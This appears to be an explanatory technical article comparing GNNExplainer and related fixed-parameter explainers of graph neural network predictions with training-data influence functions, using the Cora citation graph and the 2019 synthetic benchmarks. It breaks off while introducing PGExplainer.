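# Explaining a graph neural network's prediction: GNNExplainer and related methods compared with training-data influence

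## What is a graph neural network, and what are the two questions about its prediction?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as its input. A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes, and in most applications each node also has a list of numbers called its features. For example, a molecule can be represented as a graph whose nodes are atoms and whose edges are bonds, and a social network as a graph whose nodes are people. Like other neural networks, a GNN has parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of known examples. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and the network uses them to turn inputs into predictions.

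Someone who wants to know why a GNN made a particular prediction can look at the input or at the training data. Looking at the input means keeping the trained network fixed and searching for the nodes, edges and features that drive its output. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method of that name for doing this. Looking at the training data means working out how the network would have turned out if some node or edge had been missing during training. Influence functions, a tool from robust statistics, estimate this without retraining the network. People can easily confuse the two approaches when working with graphs, though rarely with photographs or medical records, because the same edge can be part of both the input and the training data.

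### Nodes, features and labels

The Cora dataset, a small citation graph that researchers have long used as a test case, shows how this happens. Its nodes are 2,708 machine-learning papers. Each paper has 1,433 features, one for each word in a fixed vocabulary, and a feature is 1 if the paper contains the word and 0 if it doesn't. Each paper's label is its subject, one of seven classes. *Graph Signal Processing* (2020) lists them as case-based methods, genetic algorithms, neural networks, probabilistic methods, reinforcement learning, rule learning and theory. Predicting the label of a node is called node classification.

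The edges are 5,429 citation links. *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning with Graph Embeddings* (Yang, Cohen and Salakhutdinov, 2016) records them in an adjacency matrix $A$, a square table with a row and a column for every paper. If paper $i$ cites paper $j$, then $A_{ij} = A_{ji} = 1$. The matrix does not record the direction of a citation, so information can travel in both directions between the two papers.

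Using the links improves accuracy. In the same experiments, a simple classifier that used only the words got 57.4% of Cora's test papers right. Label propagation, an older method that spreads known labels along the links and ignores the words, got 68.0%, and the best of Yang and colleagues' methods that used both words and links got 75.7%. A prediction on Cora may therefore depend on a paper's own words, its neighbours or both, and you can't tell which from the output alone.

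### Message passing

A GNN combines the two sources of information through message passing. Every node $v$ begins with a representation $h_v^0$ equal to its feature vector, and each layer of the network then replaces all the representations with new ones. Ying and colleagues describe a layer as three computations:

1. Message: for each pair of neighbouring nodes, the layer computes a vector from their current representations and from the kind of edge between them.
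2. Aggregate: for each node, the layer combines the messages from all its neighbours into one vector, for instance by adding them up.
3. Update: the layer computes the node's new representation from this combined vector and the node's old representation.

Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, had earlier shown that at least eight existing networks fit a scheme of this kind. Let $N(v)$ be the neighbours of $v$, and let $e_{uv}$ be the features of the edge between $u$ and $v$, such as the type of a chemical bond. In their version, written as a single formula, layer $l$ computes

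$$h_v^{l} = U_l\Big(h_v^{l-1},\; \sum_{u \in N(v)} M_l\big(h_v^{l-1},\, h_u^{l-1},\, e_{uv}\big)\Big).$$

Training determines the message function $M_l$ and the update function $U_l$, and both are the same for every node in the graph.

The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, makes about the simplest useful choice of these functions. Write $\tilde d_v$ for the number of neighbours of $v$ plus one. A GCN layer multiplies the vector of each neighbour $w$ by $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_v \tilde d_w}$, does the same with the node's own vector, adds everything up, multiplies the sum by a matrix $W$ of trained parameters, and sets negative entries to zero. If a paper has four links, a neighbour with two links enters the sum with weight $1/\sqrt{5 \cdot 3} \approx 0.26$, while a famous neighbour with 99 links enters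 with weight $1/\sqrt{5 \cdot 100} \approx 0.04$. For all nodes at once, and with two layers, the network is

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat A \,\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat A X W^{(0)})\, W^{(1)}\big),$$

where $X$ holds the features, $\hat A$ holds the weights just described, ReLU is the step that zeroes negative entries, and softmax turns the final numbers for each paper into seven probabilities that sum to one.

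With $H$ numbers per node in the middle layer, this network has $1{,}433H + 7H = 1{,}440H$ parameters on Cora, however many papers or links there are. The graph comes in through $\hat A$ every time the network runs and isn't stored in the parameters.

### The computation graph

After one layer, a node's representation depends on its direct neighbours. After two, it also depends on their neighbours, because the vectors it receives from its direct neighbours in the second layer already include information from the first. Kipf and Welling note that $k$ layers reach the nodes up to $k$ steps away. The nodes and edges from which a GNN computes a prediction form that prediction's computation graph. Ying and colleagues build their method on the observation that, once the parameters are fixed, the computation graph and its features fully determine the output at the node. Anyone looking for the part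 of the input behind a prediction can therefore ignore everything outside its computation graph.

How much this narrows the search depends on the graph. *Stochastic Training of Graph Convolutional Networks with Variance Reduction* (Chen, Zhu and Song, 2017) reports the average number of nodes within reach. On Cora, it is 5 for one layer (apparently including the node itself) and 37 for two, or a little over 1% of the papers. On a graph of 232,965 nodes built from Reddit, it is 101 for one layer and 10,858 for two, or nearly 5% of the nodes.

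In a GCN, the weight $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_v \tilde d_w}$ depends on how many links each node has, so cutting a link just outside the computation graph can change the weight of a node on its boundary, and therefore the output. The computation graph fully determines the output if the weights in $\hat A$ are taken as given.

### Training and predicting on one graph

Yang and colleagues drew 20 papers from each of Cora's seven classes as labelled training nodes, 140 in all, and set aside 1,000 papers for testing. Kipf and Welling kept that split and used another 500 papers to choose settings such as the size of the middle layer. The remaining 1,068 papers belong to none of these groups. Training adjusts the parameters, written together as $\theta$, to make the following loss small:

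$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, G) = -\sum_{v \in V_{\text{train}}} \ln Z_{v, y_v}.$$

Here $V_{\text{train}}$ is the set of 140 labelled papers and $Z_{v,y_v}$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class $y_v$ of paper $v$. The loss is low when the network gives high probabilities to the correct classes.

Only 140 labels appear in this sum, but the sum depends on much more of the graph. Message passing computes each $Z_v$ from the links around $v$ and the words of papers, including test papers and others whose labels are never used in training. This is transductive learning, in which training and prediction take place on one shared graph where only some nodes have labels. Yang and colleagues contrast it with inductive learning, which trains a classifier for examples that were absent during training. They note that transductive methods usually perform better because they can use the unlabeled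 test data. On Cora, "transductive" describes the experiment more than the network, since a GCN's parameters would also work on a new citation graph with the same vocabulary.

Suppose that a test paper $p$ cites a paper $q$, and that $q$ is one of the 140. When the trained network classifies $p$, the words of $q$ reach $p along their link. During training, the words of $p$ reached $q$ along the same link, entered the loss at $q$, and so helped to set the parameters. The question "What would happen without this link?" is therefore ambiguous. It could mean deleting the link from the trained network's input and running the network again, or deleting it from the graph, training a new network and checking the new prediction. Both procedures measure the importance of the link for the prediction at $p$, but they may well give different numbers.

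A link can affect the parameters a GCN learns even if neither end is a labelled paper, because message passing carries the link's effect to nearby labelled papers, whose predictions enter the loss. If both ends are more than two steps from every labelled paper, a two-layer GCN would learn the same parameters without the link, so the link can affect a prediction only as part of the input.

Graph classification, where the network predicts one label for a whole graph, is much less confusing. After the last round of message passing, a readout function combines the representations of all the nodes into a single output. Ying and colleagues use the MUTAG dataset of 4,337 molecules, labeled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium. Each molecule is a separate graph, so deleting a bond from a test molecule changes only the input, while removing a molecule from the training set changes only the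 parameters. The ambiguity returns only if someone asks about the prediction for a molecule that was in the training set.

### The two questions

To write the difference in symbols, let $f(\theta, G)$ be the output of interest, such as the probability that a network with parameters $\theta$ gives to the class "theory" for paper $p$ in graph $G$. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks*, write their evaluation function with both arguments because, as Cora illustrates, editing an edge changes both the parameters that training produces and the paths along which messages travel. Let $\theta^*(G)$ be the parameters that result from training on $G$, and let $G'$ be the same graph without one edge.

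A fixed-parameter explainer deals with the question of how the output depends on the input when the network stays the same. For a single edge, that means comparing

$$f(\theta^*(G),\, G) \quad \text{with} \quad f(\theta^*(G),\, G').$$

Removing the edge changes only the second argument. The parameters are still those that the network learned with the edge in place.

Training-data influence concerns the dependence of $\theta^*$ itself on the graph. The comparison is between

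$$\theta^*(G) \quad \text{and} \quad \theta^*(G'),$$

and then between the predictions that these two sets of parameters give. For the predictions one has to decide which graph the retrained network should run on. Putting the edge back gives $f(\theta^*(G'), G)$, which isolates the effect of the new parameters. Leaving it out gives $f(\theta^*(G'), G')$, in which both arguments differ from the original. On Cora the edge stays out unless the experimenter takes the trouble to restore it.

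The notation $\theta^*(G)$ is a simplification, because training twice on the same graph can produce different parameters. Kipf and Welling's training has this variation because it starts from random weights and randomly switches off parts of the network. A fixed-parameter explainer avoids the problem by explaining a single trained network, but an influence estimate has to separate the effect of removing the edge from the effect of chance.

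In the related-work section of *Characterizing the Influence of Graph Elements*, a paper on influence functions for GNNs, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) contrast their work with GNNExplainer and two later explainers. They grant that such methods show how local structure or node features affect a network's decisions. The major difference, they write, is that these approaches "tackle model inference with fixed parameters", whereas their own work investigates what the presence of nodes and edges in the training data contributes to decisions at prediction time. They compare the methods only by purpose and don't run an explainer beside their own estimates, so the comparison doesn't show how often the two would disagree about an edge.

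Chen and colleagues also call what they study a "counterfactual effect", by which they mean the effect of part of the graph having been missing during training. The word doesn't distinguish the two approaches, because Ying and colleagues also speak of counterfactual explanations. They mean that removing a node or an edge from the computation graph of an already trained network sharply lowers the probability of the network's prediction.

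The distinction also applies outside graphs. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) separate feature attribution, which scores parts of a test input without altering the model's parameters, from data attribution, which scores training examples by their effect on the model. They argue that both kinds of method use the same techniques (perturbations, gradients and linear approximations). If so, a reader can't tell from the technique alone which question a method answers, since one can delete an edge before or after training, and take a gradient with respect to the input or the parameters. Their notation has separate symbols for the score of an input feature and the score of a training example. This works well as long as the feature and the example are different things, but a citation link in Cora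 would need both scores.

Both kinds of method are post-hoc, meaning that people apply them to a network after training it. Chen and colleagues describe influence functions this way, and Ying and colleagues had already classed them as post-hoc methods for networks that don't operate on graphs.

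## How does GNNExplainer find the subgraph and features behind a prediction?

GNNExplainer takes a trained network and one of its predictions, and returns a small part of the prediction's computation graph and a short list of node features. It aims for the network to make the same prediction when it receives only that part. Ying and colleagues presented the method as the first that could explain any GNN on any graph task. They start from a quantity in information theory and use several approximations to reach an ordinary loss that can be minimised in a few hundred steps. Some of these approximations have much better support than others.

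### The objective

Consider again a test paper $p$ in Cora. Let $G_c$ be its computation graph and $X_c$ the features of the papers in that graph. Write $Y$ for a label drawn at random with the probabilities that the trained network gives to the seven classes. The entropy of $Y$,

$$H(Y) = -\sum_{c} P(Y=c)\,\ln P(Y=c),$$

measures how undecided the prediction is. It is 0 when one class has all the probability, and $\ln 7 \approx 1.95$ when all seven classes are equally likely.

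Now suppose that the network receives only a subgraph $G_S$ of the computation graph, with the features $X_S$ of the papers in it. The probabilities will usually change, and so will the entropy. Ying and colleagues define the best explanation as the subgraph that maximises

$$MI(Y, (G_S, X_S)) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S, X = X_S),$$

which they call the mutual information between the prediction and the explanation.

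The term $H(Y)$ comes from running the network on the whole computation graph. Neither that graph nor the network's parameters change during the search, so $H(Y)$ is the same for every candidate subgraph. Maximising the difference therefore amounts to minimising the conditional entropy $H(Y \mid G = G_S, X = X_S)$. Retraining the network for each candidate would change $H(Y)$ each time, and this equivalence would no longer follow.

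A limit $|G_S| \le K_M$ keeps the explanation small, because the whole computation graph would reproduce the prediction perfectly without explaining it. Ying and colleagues describe $K_M$ as the number of nodes in one sentence and the number of edges in the next.

### From subgraphs to a mask

Trying every subgraph is infeasible because a computation graph with $m$ edges has $2^m$ possible selections of edges. The average two-layer computation graph in Cora contains 37 papers. Connecting that many papers takes at least 36 links, which gives at least $2^{36}$, or about 69 billion, possible selections.

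Ying and colleagues get around this by letting an edge be partly present. They replace the computation graph's adjacency matrix $A_c$, whose entries are 0 or 1, with a fractional matrix $A_S$, whose entries can range from 0 to the corresponding entry of $A_c$. An edge with weight 0.5 passes on a weakened message. A small change in a weight now makes a small change in the output, so they can use gradient descent to search for the subgraph.

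One can also read each weight as the probability that the edge is present, with every edge drawn independently of the others. The matrix $A_S$ then describes a distribution $\mathcal{G}$ over subgraphs, and the task is to minimise the average conditional entropy over subgraphs drawn from it. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, use the same relaxation and estimate the average by sampling. GNNExplainer avoids sampling subgraphs. It runs the network once on the average graph, which is $A_S$ itself, and so replaces

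$$\mathbb{E}_{G_S \sim \mathcal{G}}\, H(Y \mid G = G_S, X = X_S) \quad \text{with} \quad H(Y \mid G = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{G}}[G_S], X = X_S).$$

Ying and colleagues justify the replacement with Jensen's inequality, which relates the average of a function to the function of an average. They assume that the entropy is a convex function of the graph and state that the entropy at the average graph is then an upper bound on the average entropy. For a convex function, however, the entropy at the average graph is a lower bound, and making a lower bound small doesn't guarantee that the average entropy is small.

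An example with one edge shows the size of the gap. A two-class network gives its predicted class probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and the edge's message raises $z$ from 0 to 4. The quantity to minimise is $-\ln p$, which is convex here and close to what GNNExplainer minimises in the end. If the edge is present half the time, $-\ln p$ averages 0.36 over the two graphs. Running the network once with the edge at half weight gives $z = 2$ and $-\ln p = 0.13$.

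Ying and colleagues concede that the convexity assumption doesn't hold for real neural networks, so the direction of the inequality matters less. They justify the step empirically, reporting that minimising the entropy at the average graph, with some added penalties, often led to good explanations. The step is also less of a concern if the weights end up close to 0 or 1, because when every weight is exactly 0 or 1, only one subgraph has any probability and the two quantities are equal. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He and Mishne, 2025) shows that, for a network with a single linear layer, the replacement leads to the same best subgraph as the original problem.

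Gradient descent could push a weight below 0 or above 1, so each edge gets an unrestricted number $M_{jk}$, which the sigmoid function $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$ squeezes into the permitted range. The network then runs on the masked graph

$$A_c \odot \sigma(M),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. The numbers in $M$ form the edge mask, and they are what GNNExplainer learns.

The last change is from entropy to cross-entropy. Let $\hat y$ be the class that the network originally predicted. The version of the loss that Ying and colleagues minimise in practice is

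$$-\ln P_\theta\big(Y = \hat y \mid G = A_c \odot \sigma(M),\, X = X_c\big),$$

which is small when the masked graph still gives $\hat y$ a high probability. They introduce it as a variant for users who want to know why the network chose a certain class, but it also repairs a fault in the objective. Low entropy means that the network is confident, and it may be confident in the wrong class. Suppose that a two-class network originally gave $\hat y$ a probability of 0.7. One subgraph raises this to 0.8 and another lowers it to 0.05. The entropies are 0.50 and 0.20, so minimising entropy would select the subgraph that reverses the prediction. The cross-entropies are 0.22 and 3.00, and minimising them selects the subgraph that preserves it.

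The loss also works with a different class in place of $\hat y$. For a misclassified paper, one can use the true class and search for the part of the graph that would have led the network to predict it.

### Penalties and the threshold

The cross-entropy loss alone does little to remove harmless edges, so Ying and colleagues add a penalty on size. In their experiments, this is 0.005 times the sum of the edge weights. Moving one edge from absent to fully present therefore adds 0.005 to the penalty, which lowers the total loss if the edge raises the probability of $\hat y$ from 0.900 to 0.905, but not if it raises it only to 0.904. They also penalise the entropy of each weight $\omega$, $-\omega \ln \omega - (1-\omega)\ln(1-\omega)$, which is 0.69 for an edge at half weight and 0 for one that is fully present or absent. This pushes the weights towards 0 or 1.

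He and Mishne work out how the penalties act together. The mask begins with random numbers centred on zero, which makes the weights 1/2 on average, and at 1/2 the entropy penalty has no slope. The size penalty pushes every weight down by the same amount. The first step therefore depends on whether strengthening the edge reduces the cross-entropy faster than it increases the size penalty. If it does, the weight rises above 1/2; otherwise it falls below. The entropy penalty then pushes the weight further in the same direction. As long as the cross-entropy keeps favouring that direction, the entropy penalty only speeds up this movement.

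The weights are still fractions, so they must be thresholded to give a subgraph. Ying and colleagues search for the highest threshold that leaves an explanation of at least size $K_M$, then keep the connected piece that contains the node being explained. *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology*, a review of methods for drug discovery, lists the need for an arbitrary threshold among GNNExplainer's limitations.

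### The feature mask

GNNExplainer learns a second mask $F$, with one entry for each feature. On Cora, $F$ has 1,433 entries, and the entry for a word applies to every paper in the computation graph, so the mask can show that the word mattered but not in which paper. *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) contrasts this with its own method, which selects features separately for each node.

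Multiplying a feature by zero, the obvious way to hide it, fails when the feature is already zero. Suppose the network classifies $p$ as "theory" partly because the word "neural" doesn't appear in it. The feature for "neural" is 0, so multiplying it by 0 doesn't change the prediction, and the word would look irrelevant even though its absence was evidence for "theory".

Ying and colleagues therefore replace a hidden feature with a value that it takes elsewhere:

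$$X = Z + (X_S - Z) \odot F.$$

$Z$ is drawn at random from the values that the features take among the nodes of the explanation. The sampled value replaces feature $j$ where $F_j = 0$, and the $Z$ terms cancel where $F_j = 1$, leaving the original feature. If many neighbouring papers contain "neural", some draws insert the word into $p$, the probability of "theory" falls, and training keeps the feature in the mask. $Z$ is redrawn during training so that the result depends less on any single draw. The constraint $\sum_j F_j \le K_F$ limits the features kept, just as $K_M$ limits the size of the subgraph.

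The gradients show the same thing. The derivative of the masked feature with respect to $F_j$ is $X_S - Z$ under this formula and $X_S$ under plain multiplication. For an absent word, $X_S$ is 0, so under plain multiplication the derivative is 0 and gradient descent gets no signal from that feature. $X_S - Z$ is non-zero whenever the sampled $Z$ contains the word. Sampling doesn't help if no paper in the explanation contains the word, because $Z$ is then always 0 too.

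The implementation in DGL, a software library for GNNs, omits the sampling and just multiplies the features by the mask. In the Cora example that accompanies the code, all six feature scores shown lie between 0.26 and 0.31. The penalties alone would move a score from 1/2 to about that range in 100 steps, so these features are probably words that don't occur in the computation graph.

### The procedure

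The whole method for one node fits in a few steps:

1. Extract the node's computation graph, run the trained network on it, and record the predicted class $\hat y$.
2. Give every edge a mask number in $M$ and every feature a mask number in $F$, at random around zero.
3. Repeat 100 to 300 times:
   - Draw $Z$, and use the current masks to compute the weakened edges $A_c \odot \sigma(M)$ and the partly replaced features $X$.
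   - Run the network, with its parameters $\theta$ as training left them, on these edges and features.
   - Compute the cross-entropy for $\hat y$ and add the penalties.
   - **Gradients pass through the network here.** Work backwards from the loss through every layer to obtain the gradients with respect to $M$ and $F$.
   - **Only the masks change.** Update $M$ and $F$, and leave $\theta$ alone.
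4. Remove the edges and features with low weights, and return what remains.

In code, explaining a prediction differs from training in that DGL passes the optimiser only the two masks instead of the model's parameters.

Every new prediction requires a new pair of masks and another run of step 3. *Knowledge Graphs for drug repurposing*, a review of databases and methods, points out that two runs on the same prediction can return different explanations because the masks start from random numbers.

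For a prediction about a whole graph, GNNExplainer's mask covers all the graph's edges. For a predicted link between two nodes, it learns masks for both endpoints. The explanation of a prediction for a single node tends to be connected even though no rule requires it, because an edge with no path to the node cannot affect the output. The explanation for a whole graph may be disconnected, because the readout combines all the nodes.

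### Which edges the mask keeps

Ying and colleagues argued that gradients alone suit graphs poorly. An edge is either present or absent, and the gradient with respect to its weight can be very large over a tiny interval and uninformative elsewhere. But GNNExplainer also uses gradients to adjust its mask, and He and Mishne show how closely the resulting mask can follow them. In a two-class network, if strengthening an edge raises the predicted class's score at every weight between 0 and 1, the best weight for that edge is 1, ignoring the penalties. If strengthening it lowers the score throughout that range, the best weight is 0, and in both cases the size of the effect makes no difference.

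He and Mishne tested this on graphs of 2,000 nodes, with ten red, ten blue and the rest grey. A one-layer linear network learned to tell whether a node had more red or more blue neighbours. They compared GNNExplainer's mask with a crude rule that scores an edge 1 if its gradient is above a small positive cutoff and 0 otherwise. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.998, where 1 means the scores are proportional. For a node with mostly red neighbours, GNNExplainer kept the edges to red nodes and scored those to blue and grey nodes nearly zero. The mask therefore doesn't show that blue neighbours count against the prediction while grey ones are irrelevant. Running GNNExplainer again for the opposite class recovers the edges to blue nodes.

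Larger networks don't satisfy the condition exactly. In a four-layer network that predicted the distance to an infected node, the average similarity fell to 0.85. When He and Mishne varied edge weights in networks trained on real data, few gradients changed sign in node classification, but nearly all did in graph classification. The theorem is therefore much more useful for explaining why GNNExplainer selects a citation in Cora than why it selects a bond in a molecule.

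### Is the objective really mutual information?

Strictly defined, mutual information measures how much learning the value of one random variable reduces uncertainty about another, averaged over all the values the first could take. Ying and colleagues' objective, however, conditions on one particular subgraph and does not average over alternatives.

GNNExplainer's objective can be negative, which mutual information never is. Suppose a two-class network gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on the full computation graph and 0.5 and 0.5 on a subgraph. The entropies are then 0.33 and 0.69, and the objective is −0.37.

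Treating the subgraph as random, as the relaxation does, brings the formula closer to the strict definition but creates another problem. The mutual information is then

$$I(Y; G_S) = H(\bar Y) - \mathbb{E}_{G_S \sim \mathcal{G}}\, H(Y \mid G = G_S),$$

where $\bar Y$ has the class probabilities averaged over all subgraphs drawn from $\mathcal{G}$. These averages depend on $\mathcal{G}$, so $H(\bar Y)$ is no longer constant and the argument for dropping it fails. Maximising the strict quantity would also produce useless explanations. If $\mathcal{G}$ settles on a single subgraph, as the penalties encourage it to, the mutual information is exactly zero, because something that never varies carries no information. A coin toss between two subgraphs that lead the network to opposite classes would score $\ln 2$, the maximum for two classes.

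Later papers state the conditions more carefully. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Node Similarity on Graphs* (2024) first assumes that the mask is a sample of a random variable, and describes the cross-entropy loss as an approximation. *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) presents GNNExplainer and several successors as cases of the graph information bottleneck, which looks for a subgraph that is informative about the label but contains little information about the rest of the input. If the input graph varies, as it does across a dataset of molecules, the explanation cannot alter the distribution of labels, so $H(Y)$ is constant. That reading fits an explainer trained on many graphs, but not GNNExplainer's search for the subgraph behind one prediction.

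Judging by its loss, GNNExplainer looks for a small subgraph that is sufficient for the network to repeat its prediction. *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* likewise finds that the objective captures only sufficiency. Ying and colleagues motivate the objective partly with counterfactuals, but the loss never measures what happens when the explanation is removed. Suppose $p$ has two neighbours and either would be enough for the network to predict "theory". The size penalty favours keeping just one of the links, but deleting that link from the full graph would not change the prediction.

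Even a subgraph that is sufficient to reproduce the prediction can be a misleading explanation. *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) objects that "the same outcomes do not guarantee the same causes". A network might compute its usual answer differently on a small subgraph than on the full graph, and the loss would be just as low.

### Prototypes for a class

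Ying and colleagues also sketch a way to explain a whole class. They average the final representations of all the nodes that the network assigns to the class and use the explanation of the node closest to that average as a reference. They then align the other explanations with the reference, node by node, and take the median of the adjacency matrices to get a prototype. The median keeps edges that most of the explanations share and drops unusual ones. For mutagenic molecules, the prototype contained a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygen atoms, a group that chemists already associated with mutations. The appendix describes the procedure for sets of ten explanations and says that efficient methods need more research, chiefly because noisy graphs are hard to align.

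### The 2019 experiments

To measure whether explanations were right, Ying and colleagues built four artificial graphs and planted small patterns, or motifs, in them. They made each node's label depend on its place in a motif, so that they could treat the motif as the correct explanation.

- **BA-Shapes** starts from a 300-node random graph of the Barabási–Albert type, in which a few nodes have very many links. To randomly chosen nodes they attached 80 five-node "houses", and then added random edges as noise. The four classes are the top, middle and bottom of a house, and nodes outside the houses. The nodes have no informative features.
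- **BA-Community** joins two such graphs. Its nodes have features that depend on which of the two they belong to, and there are eight classes.
- **Tree-Cycles** attaches six-node rings to a balanced binary tree with eight levels. The network has to tell ring nodes from tree nodes.
- **Tree-Grid** uses three-by-three grids in place of rings.

The GNNExplainer paper gives 80 motifs for both tree datasets. Luo and colleagues, who rebuilt the benchmark, count 871 nodes in Tree-Cycles, which is consistent with a 511-node tree and 60 rings rather than 80. They count 1,231 nodes in Tree-Grid, which is consistent with 80 grids.

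Ying and colleagues trained one network on each dataset, to an accuracy of at least 95%, and compared GNNExplainer with two simple alternatives. One scores each edge by the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the adjacency matrix. The other uses a graph attention network, a type of GNN that learns a weight for every edge, and averages those weights over the layers. The attention network had to be trained separately, so its scores explain a different model from the one used for GNNExplainer and the gradients.

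| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.815 | 0.882 | 0.925 |
| BA-Community | 0.739 | 0.750 | 0.836 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.824 | 0.905 | 0.948 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.612 | 0.667 | 0.875 |

The paper calls these scores "explanation accuracy". *Preserve, Promote, or Attack?* (2021), which repeats three rows of the comparison, identifies the measure as AUC, the area under a curve that plots true against false positives. AUC depends only on how the edges are ranked. It equals the chance that a random motif edge scores higher than a random edge outside the motif, so guessing would give 0.5. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) lists GNNExplainer's plain accuracies beside the same four AUCs. The accuracies are lower, ranging from 0.729 on BA-Shapes to 0.862 on Tree-Cycles.

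Ying and colleagues report that GNNExplainer beat the alternatives by 17.1% on average and by up to 43.0% on Tree-Grid. Both figures are relative gains. The 17.1% is the average of all eight comparisons in the table, and the 43.0% is the gain over attention. On Tree-Grid, the gain over gradients is 31%. The average gain over gradients is 13%, mostly because of Tree-Grid, and the gain is just under 5% on BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles. The 2019 results thus support a large advantage on one dataset and a modest one on the others.

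For the artificial graphs, Ying and colleagues also set $K_M$ to the size of the true motif. This probably doesn't affect the AUCs, which use the edge scores before any threshold. But it affects the subgraphs in the paper's illustrations, where GNNExplainer recovers houses, rings and grids that the alternatives miss. Someone explaining a prediction on Cora wouldn't know this size. On the real datasets they set $K_M$ to 10, and they allowed five features on all datasets.

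The real datasets were the molecules of MUTAG, which Ying and colleagues' code lists as Mutagenicity, and 2,000 discussion threads from Reddit. In the Reddit graphs, nodes are users, and an edge means one user replied to another. The network had to distinguish question-and-answer forums such as r/AskReddit from general discussion forums such as r/atheism. The paper reports no score for the explanations on either dataset and shows selected examples instead. In the question-and-answer threads, GNNExplainer picked out two or three users with links to many others, which is consistent with a few experts answering many questions. In the discussions, it picked out tree-like patterns of replies to a single topic.

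In the molecules, GNNExplainer found carbon rings and the chemical groups NH₂ and NO₂, which earlier research had linked to mutations. Luo and colleagues dispute part of this success because carbon rings are also common in harmless molecules, so they can't be what separates the two classes. In the molecule they show, GNNExplainer returned carbon rings and only part of an NO₂ group.

The planted motifs have their own weakness, because they reflect how Ying and colleagues assigned the labels, and a network can reach 95% accuracy without using the whole motif. Later researchers have tested GNNExplainer in other ways. For example, *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task* (Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov, 2026) examined its performance and stability.

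## How do other explainers of a trained network work?

GNNExplainer runs the network a few hundred times for each prediction. It also scores edges that oppose the prediction near zero, the same as edges that don't matter. Other fixed-parameter explainers avoid one or both of these limits. Some compute scores from the network's gradients, some train a second network to produce masks, and some search through subgraphs directly. Another group looks for a small edit that changes the prediction, rather than for what supports it.

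### Gradient scores

Let $x$ list all the inputs to a prediction: the features of every node and a weight for every edge, with 1 for an edge that exists. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the trained network gives to its predicted class. Training works backwards through the network to get derivatives with respect to the parameters, and the same procedure gives the derivatives with respect to the inputs. Three common scores use them:

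- **Saliency** is the size of the derivative, $|\partial f/\partial x_i|$.
- **Input×Gradient** is $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$.
- **Integrated Gradients** averages the derivative along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$, such as a graph without edges, to the real input:

$$(x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

Suppose one edge with weight $w$ gives the predicted class a probability of $1/(1+e^{-4w})$. The probability is 0.98 with the edge ($w=1$) and 0.50 without it ($w=0$), so the edge matters. But the curve is almost flat at $w=1$, where its slope is 0.07, so saliency and Input×Gradient both give the edge a score of only 0.07. Integrated Gradients gives it 0.48, because its scores always add up to $f(x)-f(x')$. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* lists this flattening, called saturation, and noise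 in the gradients as weaknesses of gradient explanations. Integrated Gradients avoids saturation but needs more runs of the network, and most of those runs use graphs with fractional edges, which did not appear in its training data.

Input×Gradient also gives a score of zero to every word absent from a Cora paper, since $x_i = 0$. Saliency can give a high score to an absent word or to a link that doesn't exist. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, describe gradient methods as simple and efficient, but object that they come from work on images and ignore what is special about graphs.

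### Relevance propagation

GNN-LRP, which Schnake and colleagues introduced in 2020, divides the output among walks through the graph. If a two-layer GCN had no ReLU step, its raw score for class $c$ at paper $p$ would be a plain sum,

$$\sum_{b}\sum_{a}\hat A_{pb}\,\hat A_{ba}\; x_a W^{(0)} w_c,$$

where $w_c$ is the column of $W^{(1)}$ for that class. Each term belongs to one walk, from $a$ to $b$ to $p$, and is the exact contribution of $a$'s words along that route. A walk may also stay at a paper for a step, because a GCN includes each node's own vector in its sum.

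With ReLU the score no longer splits so neatly, so GNN-LRP starts from the output and shares it out one layer at a time. Suppose that number $k$ in the representation of node $v$ has received relevance $R_{v,k}$. Number $j$ at node $u$ in the layer below then gets

$$\frac{\hat A_{vu}\,h_{u,j}\,W^{\uparrow}_{jk}}{\sum_{u',j'}\hat A_{vu'}\,h_{u',j'}\,W^{\uparrow}_{j'k}}\;R_{v,k}, \qquad W^{\uparrow}=W+\gamma\max(0,W).$$

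The shares are proportional to what each input contributed and add up to $R_{v,k}$, so no relevance is lost. A walk's score includes only the share that passes through its nodes.

The constant $\gamma$ increases the positive weights and keeps the denominator away from zero. If two inputs contribute 3 and −2.9 to a number whose relevance is 1, their shares without $\gamma$ are 30 and −29. With $\gamma = 1$, the positive contribution doubles, and the shares become about 1.9 and −0.9.

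Negative relevance means that a walk counted against the prediction, which GNNExplainer's mask cannot show. But the list of scores is long. If every paper had four links, 25 walks would end at $p$ in a two-layer network and 125 in a three-layer one.

### Training one explainer for many predictions

PGExplainer, by Luo and colleagues, replaces GNNExplainer's separate masks with a small neural network that produces a mask for any prediction. To explain the prediction at node $v$, this second network takes the representations $z$ that the trained GNN computed for the two ends of an edge and for $v$, and returns a score:

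$$s_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}_\psi\big([z_i;\, z_j;\, z_v]\big).$$

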